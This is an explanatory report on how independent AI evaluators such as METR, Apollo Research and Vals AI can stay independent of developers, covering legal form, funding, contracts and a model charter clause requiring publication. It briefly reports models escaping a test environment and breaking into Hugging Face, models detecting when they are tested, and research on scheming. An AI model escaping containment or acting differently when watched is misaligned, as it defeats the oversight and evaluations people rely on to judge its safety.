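# Keeping independent AI evaluators independent: legal form, funding, contracts and the duty to publish

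## What independent AI evaluators do, and how developers can influence them

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models or review developers' claims about the models' safety. They report on what the models can do and how dangerous they might be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop these models. A developer can influence an evaluator because it owns the model, decides who sees it before release and sometimes pays for the evaluation. How far anyone can rely on the resulting report depends on factors such as the evaluator's legal form, its sources of income and what its contracts allow it to publish.

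Much of the work consists of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, rather than how it usually behaves. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with a biological weapon but still be able to give that help. Researchers give the model questions or tasks and score the results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and probably the best-known evaluator, measures the length of tasks that models can finish without human help. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Other evaluations look for misbehaviour, such as lying, or examine a developer's safety procedures.

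Developers are among the first to read evaluation results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides whether to release a model. Developers then publish some of the results in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model, often with little detail on method. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, by a reporter who visited METR, describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart of task lengths, and OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other on it. The same result can therefore serve as a warning or an advertisement, so developers don't always want a low score.

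Evaluators have to use judgement about what a test result means, and outside pressure can influence that judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Who the evaluators are

The main types of evaluator differ in who funds and owns them. METR is a nonprofit funded mostly by donations. It says its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It has accepted no money from AI companies, but it does use free tokens, the units by which developers meter use of their models. Apollo Research, whose research includes deception by AI models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors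 must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Vals AI is an ordinary venture-funded company that scores models on the work of lawyers, bankers and engineers.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. In July 2025, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of AI agents by several countries' institutes (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). The types of evaluator partly overlap. The UK institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

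Independent evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they test. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compared that with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, the figure in METR's most recent tax filing. The comparison is loose because commitments are promises of money and the filing counts money received during a year, but the increase is clear enough. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

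Vals AI grew faster from a smaller base. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026), the chief executive's announcement, reported a $40 million funding round at a $400 million valuation, with revenue at eight times the figure for all of 2025. CNBC reported that the company's staff grew from eight to roughly 30 within the year. By comparison, the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

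The growth came with a sudden rise in demand. During a safety test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write the post-mortem, and METR took no payment for it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with almost as much access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and on 29 September executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

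Nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, what they would be allowed to see, or whom they would report to. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies wanted to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight shortly before selling shares to the public. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI catastrophe. Evidently, an evaluator that is independent of developers can still be distrusted because of its donors.

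### One evaluation, from request to report

A developer can influence an evaluation before the review begins by choosing the evaluator and the question, as Anthropic did with METR's review in the second half of 2026. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a risk report that August, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then invited METR to examine the claim, Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI).

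METR set out its terms with Anthropic at the start of its report, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. According to the repost, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings relied on the redacted material.

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks on the work. They had access to internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. Anthropic shared a lot more than they expected, but their access was still restricted. A developer can influence an evaluation at this stage through what it offers, because an evaluator can't ask for a data set it doesn't know exists.

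Developers can also influence evaluations through the time they allow for them, and METR was lucky in this respect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

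METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, along with the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, saying that the material could help other developers. METR was free to reach and publish its own overall conclusions, but conceded that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Publishing a finding that was awkward for Anthropic still had some value, but the redactions left readers without the means to check it.

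METR had used a slightly different procedure earlier in the year, for a report on the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. It first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report's conclusions or wording.

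One more opening for influence comes after publication, when the developer decides whether to invite the same evaluator again.

### Four channels of influence

The most obvious way developers can influence evaluators is through money. Vals AI's business depends on developers paying it to test their models, according to Inc. Russia, and Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT. The comparison somewhat understates the problem, because the College Board can easily do without one student's fee, while an evaluator of leading models has only a handful of developers as possible customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that after an unflattering report an auditor might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic is paying directly for the evaluators it is embedding from the consulting firm Accenture, but says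 that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Developers can use access to unreleased models to influence even evaluators who refuse their money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that developers give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model, and that they often shared a single connection to it with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. METR disclosed in a report that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." This incentive exists even if developers never threaten anyone, but neither Chan nor METR described a finding that had changed because of it.

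Careers and shareholdings can also influence evaluators. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool; METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described developers hiring outside experts away from universities and compared this to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Hashim noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times what a typical American professor in economics, philosophy or political science does, and the chance to see a developer's work from the inside may attract people more than the salary. A researcher who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason to be tactful when evaluating it. Someone who kept shares from an earlier job at a developer has a more direct reason, since they lose money if a bad report lowers the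 shares' value.

Evaluators learn a good deal from a developer's staff, so the careers of those staff matter too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators have less to report if staff stop talking to them.

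Finally, an evaluator may have other business with AI developers. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies, and the two firms' press releases about their evaluation partnership did not address the possible conflict of interest. Scale AI, which primarily provides training data for AI, is an earlier case. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the institute, a government body, chose the company as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Even if the testing fees created no conflict, a firm in either position could still have a large customer it did not want to lose.

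### What gets tested, and what gets reported

Developers can use any of these channels to influence an evaluator's research agenda (which models and dangers it examines) or its results (what it reports about them). A safeguard can protect one without protecting the other. For example, a contract clause that denies the developer editorial control protects the results, but it doesn't give the evaluator access to a model that the developer wants to withhold.

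METR's record suggests how much access to models can shape an evaluator's agenda. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks whether a developer took part. Twelve were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Limited staff and METR's own priorities may explain part of this pattern. But although METR refuses payment, that does not give it access to other companies' unreleased models.

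Conversely, an evaluator sometimes chooses its own questions and writes its own tests, but its contract lets the developer remove results from its report.

Adan and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to define independent evaluation. Under their definition, evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developers they assess or from whoever provides the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and to keep operating over time, so an evaluator that is free to publish anything but runs out of computing credits would not meet the definition.

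Their framework divides power over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to choose the targets, set the tasks and scoring, and write up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access. The agenda and the results both fall mainly under design authority, but a developer that controls the infrastructure can influence either. The researchers applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. Only two projects rated high, and both controlled their own infrastructure. This is only a pattern in a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that it is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

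They also looked at three joint tests by national AI safety institutes to see whether the African pattern simply reflected a lack of money. It seems not to. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya. Canada translated, annotated and analysed, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. The documents don't show whether Canada wanted this role.

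Adan and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to evaluators such as METR, though they plan to study evaluators in high-income countries. Their coding rules suggest how METR would probably score. A philanthropic grant counts as infrastructure the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, while a provider's free credits count as only partly controlled. METR would therefore do well on funding and less well on computing. For access to unreleased models, it would depend on the developers, as everyone outside those companies does.

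## Choosing a legal form: nonprofit, public benefit corporation, ordinary company or public body

METR, Apollo Research, Vals AI and the UK AI Security Institute each have a different legal form, and together they cover the realistic choices for a new evaluator. The form determines who owns the organisation, who can sue its directors and what happens to any surplus. None of the four forms imposes a general duty to publish test results, although American tax law mildly encourages nonprofits to publish. A founder who wants such a duty has to write it into the charter.

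Rules vary by country and by American state. For companies, Delaware law matters most. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) cites a count in which 77% of the American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1995 and 2020 had incorporated there.

| | US nonprofit | Delaware PBC | Ordinary Delaware company | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody | Stockholders | Stockholders | The state |
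| Who can sue over a neglected purpose | Attorney general; in many states, directors | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares | Stockholders, but only over harm to the company or themselves | Rarely anyone |
| Surplus | Stays in the organisation | Growth or dividends | Growth or dividends | Public budget |
| Compulsory disclosure | Yearly public tax return | Statement to stockholders every two years | No public report while privately held | Records on request, with exemptions |
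| Changing the form | Hard, because assets must stay charitable | Board and a majority of voting shares | Board and a majority of voting shares | A decision by ministers or legislators |

### Nonprofits

A nonprofit can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it has no owners to receive that money. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code bars a charity from distributing its earnings to insiders, though it can pay them reasonable salaries. An insider who takes more than the work is worth owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't pay the money back. For an evaluator, the ban removes one reason to please developers, since nobody holds shares that gain value when a large customer renews its contract. But if developers' fees fund the staff's salaries, the staff may worry about losing a customer as much as people at any company do.

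State attorneys general are the main regulators of American nonprofits. Their most prominent recent case in AI was OpenAI's restructuring, which the Grunin Center at New York University covers in *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026). When OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a PBC in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards that mission, but nobody specified which measures the report should use.

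The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI drew this scrutiny largely because of its size and visibility, and notes that attorneys general have limited capacity. An evaluator with 50 employees probably wouldn't get the same attention unless somebody complained.

Most nonprofits also have to file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It covers income, spending, the pay of directors and senior staff, and business dealings with insiders. But charities can usually black out their donors' names on the public copy, and they report fee income by type of service, so a reader often can't tell which developer paid. The form has no place for test findings. Returns also arrive late. As of August 2026, METR's most recent return covered 2024.

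The closest any of the four forms comes to a duty to publish is a tax rule for nonprofits. Scientific research counts as a charitable purpose only if it serves the public interest, and publishing the results is one way to meet that test. Under the Internal Revenue Service's Revenue Ruling 76-296 (1976), research that a company commissions from a nonprofit fails the test if the nonprofit withholds the results or delays publishing them much longer than it needs to secure ownership rights. The nonprofit then owes tax on the income from that research, and doing a lot of it could endanger its tax exemption. However, the agency can't order anyone to publish, and an evaluator can base its exemption on another purpose, such as education.

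Nonprofits are hard to convert to another legal form. Charitable assets have to remain charitable, so a successor company must pay fair value for them, as Apollo Research did for its intellectual property when it became a PBC in January 2026. Delaware also bars nonprofit corporations from merging with PBCs.

### Ordinary companies and public bodies

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company answer to its stockholders, and many lawyers think this obliges them to pursue the stockholders' long-term wealth. But as Dammann explains in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), a board that wants to protect other people only needs to declare that doing so is good for stockholders in the long run. An evaluator's board could easily argue this about an unflattering report, since customers pay for scores that others believe. The ordinary form therefore allows candour but gives nobody the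 right to insist on it. Outsiders also see very little, because a private American company doesn't have to publish accounts.

A public body has no owners to enrich and can't go bankrupt after offending a developer, but it answers to politicians. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and ministers can change its priorities without a new law. In 2025 the British and US governments each renamed their AI Safety Institute without needing legislation. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

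Freedom-of-information laws give outsiders a right to request a public body's records, but not a private evaluator's. But these laws have wide exemptions for trade secrets, confidential information and national security, and a report on an unreleased model's ability to help with weapons could fall under all three.

### What Delaware's PBC law requires

A PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation with a few extra rules, set out in eight short sections (361 to 368) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. General company law still applies to PBCs wherever the subchapter has no rule of its own (section 361), and the extra rules don't affect other corporations (section 368).

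Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. Section 364 requires a similar notice on stock certificates. A public benefit is defined very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. An evaluator could promise to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, for example, or to inform the public about what AI models can do. The second promise would make withholding a report harder to defend, but the directors would still have to weigh it against other considerations.

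Section 365 sets out the directors' central duty, which is to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. There is no formula for the balance and no rule that the public benefit comes first. Directors meet their obligations if their decision is "informed and disinterested" and some person of sound judgement would approve it. Owning stock in the PBC doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

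Directors also owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Members of the public therefore can't sue an evaluator for breaking a promise in its charter to protect them from dangerous AI. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, failing to meet the balancing duty doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Boards that ignore the balancing duty therefore run little risk of financial liability, as Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon concluded in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021).

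Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement about the public benefit at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts about the company's success by those standards, and an overall assessment. The company needn't show the statement to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require public release. The charter or bylaws can also require more frequent statements or outside certification.

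Most other states with benefit corporations (the more common name for the same idea) follow a model law that requires companies to publish the report on their websites every year. A representative of B Lab, the nonprofit behind the model law, complained to Murray (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015) about Delaware's weaker version. But even under the model law, the report covers a company's general social and environmental performance, so an evaluator could comply without publishing any test results.

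Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 they must own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Vals AI isn't a PBC, but at an evaluator with its $400 million valuation, 2% would be worth $8 million. Stockholders with that much are mostly founders and investors, who may have the most to lose from offending a developer. An employee who holds only options owns no shares yet and can't sue.

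Stockholders can also abandon the PBC form. Chen and Mezzanotti report that becoming a PBC, or ceasing to be one, originally required the approval of 90% of the shares. Delaware cut the threshold to two thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020.

### A report that the developer wants held

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test a model three weeks before release. The evaluator finds that the model could give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, which puts it over a danger threshold. The developer asks the evaluator to hold back the report, but the contract leaves that decision to the evaluator.

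If the evaluator is an ordinary company, its board can publish the report right away or agree to wait. Stockholders who dislike the choice can replace the directors, but a court would almost never order publication, because keeping a large customer is an obvious business reason for silence. The developer has no legal means of stopping the report, but it can put pressure on the board by mentioning that it will soon choose an evaluator for its next model. Until the report was published, only the developer and the evaluator's own people would know it existed.

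A PBC's board has the same choice and a better defence if it publishes. When an investor complains about the lost customer, the directors can point to the named public benefit, and section 365 protects them. But it protects them just as well if they hold back the report. They could reason that waiting serves the public better, because the developer will fix the problem quietly and losing access would end the evaluator's safety work, and in some cases they might be right. A court would ask only whether the decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement. Stockholders with 2% of the shares could sue if they knew about the report, but the statement they receive might be two years away, and the board could fill it with the number of assessments completed.

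A nonprofit has no stockholders who can punish its directors for publishing. If the directors hold back a report, the attorney general can investigate whether they have betrayed the charity's purpose, and in many states a dissenting director can sue. The wording of that purpose affects what the directors can defend. METR describes its mission as being to "discover and publish evidence" about AI capabilities and risks, so its board would struggle to justify suppressing a finding but could more easily justify a delay. Attorneys general usually pursue misused money, and they are unlikely to notice one late report, which Form 990 wouldn't reveal.

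At a government body, a minister or agency head can order or forbid publication. The developer would normally provide the model voluntarily rather than pay for the test, so a request from it not to publish would still carry some weight. Outsiders have a better chance here of learning that an unpublished report exists, because a journalist can ask the body for all its reports on a given model. In Britain, the body would usually have to confirm whether it held any, even if it refused to release them. In the US, the developer could go to court to block the release of confidential business information.

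If the contract gives the developer a right to approve publication, the developer can ask a court to stop any of the three private evaluators from publishing. The purpose stated in an evaluator's charter is no defence to a breach of contract.

### A charter clause that would create the duty

To change these outcomes, a clause would have to settle what the evaluator publishes, when, what it may leave out and who decides. It would also have to give somebody outside the evaluator both the knowledge and the power to insist. For a Delaware company, it might read:

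> The corporation shall publish the results of every assessment of an AI model within 60 days after testing ends, whether or not it has completed a written report. It may withhold details only if a majority of the directors who have no financial tie to the developer find in writing that publication would reveal a trade secret or materially help someone cause serious harm. It shall always publish the name of the model, its conclusion on each danger threshold, and a general description of what it has withheld and at whose request. If an assessment ends early, the corporation shall publish that fact and the reason. It shall not agree to terms that would prevent it from complying with this article. It shall notify the holder of the Class M share within seven days of beginning any assessment. The holder may inspect the results and sue to enforce this article, which may not be amended without the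 holder's consent.

The deadline runs from the end of testing because a board could otherwise leave an awkward report in draft forever. The exception for details is needed because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. But the developer doesn't decide which details are withheld, and the evaluator must still publish its conclusion. In the example above, the public would learn within 60 days that the model had passed the threshold. That could still be after the model's release, so an evaluator that wants to inform the release decision would need a shorter deadline.

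The ban on contrary terms exists because a charter doesn't automatically override a contract. Under section 124 of Delaware's corporation law, a contract generally remains valid even if the company had no power to sign it. A developer could therefore still rely on an approval right it had negotiated, although a stockholder could ask a court to intervene. The evaluator needs to put the same publication terms into each contract, and the charter gives its negotiators a reason not to concede them.

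The company would issue the Class M share, a single share with special rights, to a university, foundation or other body without ties to developers. Without that share, enforcement of the publication clause would fall to the ordinary stockholders, who could delete the clause by majority vote. The 2% threshold in section 367 covers suits over the balancing duty, so on a plain reading it wouldn't block a suit over a separate publication clause. But Dorff and colleagues found little case law on PBC directors' duties, so a careful founder would also sign a contract giving the same outside body a right to sue. The clause belongs in the charter, which is a public record, rather than the bylaws, which outsiders don't normally see.

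A nonprofit could put much the same text in its articles. It has no shares to issue, but it could make the outside body a member and require its consent to any amendment. The attorney general could enforce the clause, and a donor could make publication a condition of its grant. An ordinary company could adopt the clause without becoming a PBC. For a public body, the equivalent would be a duty in the law that establishes it, because ministers can revise a policy.

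A strict clause might drive away developers, who can take their models to an evaluator with a more flexible charter. This would be less likely if several leading evaluators adopted the same terms.

### What benefit corporations do in practice

Research on benefit corporations comes from other industries and covers paperwork and fundraising more than conduct, but it is directly relevant to whether a publication duty would work. In July 2014 Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. All four states required companies to put the report online, or to give it to anyone who asked if they had no website. Of the 123 companies, 100 were still active, and only eight had a report.

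Murray had expected 30% to 60% of the companies to comply. They were young and often tiny, and one manager seemed to think that a business without revenue was exempt. The sample is also old, and a company can do a lot of good without reporting it. Even so, these companies had a clear legal duty to publish something fairly harmless, and nearly all of them failed to do so. Most states had no specific penalty, and customers had no right to sue. An evaluator's duty to publish findings that hurt its own customer would need much better enforcement.

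Larger companies could in principle make up for a weak statute in their charters. Dammann checked whether they do by examining the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies awaiting a merger. Only four required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Thirteen of the other 15 protected other parts of their charters with such a requirement, so their lawyers knew how to write one. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

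Nine of the 19 had shares with unequal voting rights, which can protect the mission as long as the founders who hold the extra votes believe in it. Dammann counted these shares, the stronger voting rules and certification by B Lab as signs of commitment, found at least one at 16 companies, and thought this eased fears that the form was just for show. That seems a little generous, because certification reflects a company's past record and doesn't bind it in future. A more useful finding for founders is that companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs tended to have stronger charters.

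There is little evidence on how PBCs behave, and it is not encouraging. In Dammann's comparison, the PBCs had essentially the same board make-up and environmental, social and governance ratings as ordinary companies. But those ratings are a crude measure, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 19.

In early 2026 the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, contracts giving it wide discretion over how to use their AI models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an additional limit on use. The Grunin Center concluded that the legal form hadn't constrained either company in this case. Each could plausibly claim to be balancing its interests as the law required.

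There is better evidence on funding. Dorff and colleagues collected 707 funding rounds for 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019 and compared them with other deals by the same investors. Conventional venture firms did invest in PBCs, but in smaller amounts. The median round was $2 million, against $2.9 million for ordinary start-ups, and in later-stage rounds it was $5 million against $21 million. The researchers said their data couldn't show whether PBCs were claiming a social purpose only for appearance.

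Chen and Mezzanotti had data up to the end of 2024 and a much larger comparison group, and they found no such disadvantage. Among Delaware start-ups that incorporated between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of the others. After they controlled for year, industry and location, the gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points, which is still large. The average PBC deal was slightly bigger, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million, and among deals made by the same investors, those with PBCs were somewhat more likely to end in a stock-market listing. Averages and medians can differ a lot in venture capital, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. But the recent evidence gives founders little reason to fear that PBC status will put investors off.

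Chen and Mezzanotti think the main reason is that some investors want a social purpose. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with social aims. When states restricted public pension funds from considering such aims, the share of local start-ups that chose the PBC form fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Evaluators that become PBCs may therefore depend on the continued interest of a fairly specialised group of investors.

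It is unclear whether a company's legal form affects its survival. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed California companies from 2012 and 2013 until 2025. By then, 18 of the 99 benefit corporations (18%) were still active, compared with 34 of the 138 ordinary companies (25%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a real disadvantage for benefit corporations.

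### The case for and against a PBC

An evaluator needs money for computing power, engineers and specialists in fields such as biology, and a PBC can raise it by selling shares. Apollo Research (2026) said it converted because it expected demand for its work to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Nonprofits can raise large sums too, and METR's recent donation commitments exceeded Vals AI's funding round. But METR is unusually well known, and a new evaluator can't count on donations on that scale.

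Hiring may be an even better argument for choosing a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC can offer its staff shares, as developers do, while a nonprofit can't. But employees who own shares have a personal stake in keeping customers happy.

The PBC also has a legal advantage over an ordinary company when the board wants to do the right thing. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards which take the balancing duty seriously will consider all of a decision's harms and benefits, including financial ones, rather than only its effect on profit. An evaluator's directors can therefore publish a damaging report without having to pretend that doing so will be profitable.

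The law does little about boards that don't take the duty seriously. Michael Dorff, who co-wrote the venture study and supports the form, has called benefit-corporation laws "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, arguing that at best these laws help companies that already wish to behave responsibly. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the Delaware statute still provides now that shareholders can freely abandon the form.

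This problem is especially serious for an evaluator. When a food company neglects its public benefit, its customers may notice and complain. But if an evaluator withholds a finding at its paying customer's request, that customer has no reason to complain, and nobody else knows that anything was withheld.

An evaluator that mainly writes public reports on risk should probably be a nonprofit if it can find enough donors. A public benefit corporation makes more sense for one that also sells products or needs a lot of capital quickly. It is a modest improvement on an ordinary company, but a good publication clause would protect independence more than the choice between those two forms. A founder who wants such a clause should adopt it before selling any shares, because investors could vote it down.

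## Protecting the mission after taking investors' money

Stockholders can vote out a public benefit corporation's directors and rewrite its charter. An evaluator that sells shares therefore needs extra safeguards to protect its mission when investors' interests conflict with it. Apollo Research is the most useful case because it began as a nonprofit and announced some safeguards when it took venture capital. Apollo mainly tests whether models "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

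### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo considered becoming a PBC from the start. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2023), wrote that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that both sold and increased safety. He would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, and he warned that trying to maximise profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives". At the time, Apollo was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. It later received a philanthropic grant of $2,178,700 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

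On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research announced the conversion. It cited growing demand for its work and argued that safety research and tools were so far behind what was needed that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. These arguments are about scale and don't address Hobbhahn's earlier worry about incentives. Apollo gave no figures for the demand or for what it could have raised from donors instead.

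Until then Apollo had operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. Apollo hired an outside firm to set a fair price for the intellectual property that the new company wanted from the nonprofit. The company paid the assessed price, which Apollo didn't disclose. This procedure is sensible, but Apollo's leaders were moving to the buyer, which would gain from a low valuation, so a careful sponsor would want its own valuation as well. Apollo didn't mention one. Apollo hadn't decided the nonprofit's future, but said the remaining money would go towards the original mission, for example by helping to build the field of AI evaluation.

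The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, and nine other investors joined, including the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take, which probably gave it some freedom to choose those who would accept limits on their power. None of the investors it named was an AI developer. But Apollo didn't reveal how much it had raised, what share of the company it had sold, or whether any of the investors also owned stakes in developers. An investor with a large stake in a developer could gain more from a reassuring report on that developer than from Apollo's profits.

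Apollo raised the money to build products and set up a separate team to build them. Donors would continue to pay part of the cost of some research and of its governance work, which includes advising governments. Under this split, work that nobody will buy doesn't have to compete for investors' money, but it is protected only as long as the donations continue.

### One vote in three, then two in six

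Apollo's main safeguard is a new kind of board member called a mission director. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission before other considerations. They hold the third and sixth seats on the board. The board had three seats when Apollo made the announcement, so Daniel Kokotajlo was the only mission director. Apollo will add a second only if the board grows to six.

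Mission directors will therefore have at most a third of the votes. The table shows how many other directors they would have to persuade, assuming everyone attends, each director has one vote and a simple majority decides.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Allies needed to block a decision | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
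| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The mission director is weakest on a board of five, where the other four can pass a motion even if one of them votes against it. A board of six is better, because the two mission directors need only one ally to tie the vote and defeat the motion. But they can't block anything by themselves unless the charter gives them a veto or requires a larger majority. A two-thirds rule wouldn't be enough, since the other four directors make up exactly two thirds of a board of six. A three-quarters rule would work with six seats, but not with four or five.

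A mission director who is always outvoted can still be useful. Under Delaware law, any director may inspect the company's records for purposes related to the role. A mission director could therefore find out that the company had withheld a report, which outsiders usually can't do. Directors have to keep company secrets, so a mission director couldn't publish the report themselves. But they could argue for publication, put their objection in the minutes and, if that failed, resign. A resignation in protest would be quite damaging to a company that sells trustworthy assessments.

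How much Kokotajlo can risk such a conflict depends on who can remove him, and Apollo hasn't said. If it is a Delaware company with ordinary rules, stockholders elect the directors, and a majority can remove one without giving a reason. Apollo also hasn't said whether mission directors have a veto, or whether the company has any duty to publish its findings. The legal force of the "special mandate" is unclear too, because Delaware's balancing duty applies to every director of a PBC and the statute has no separate category for mission directors. A mandate that appeared only in a board policy would probably do little to change that duty.

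Apollo requires mission directors to be independent of the company and its funders, but did not mention independence from AI developers. This seems a small worry in the case of Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, whose models Apollo assesses. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. A future mission director might have closer ties to a developer and be less willing to offend it.

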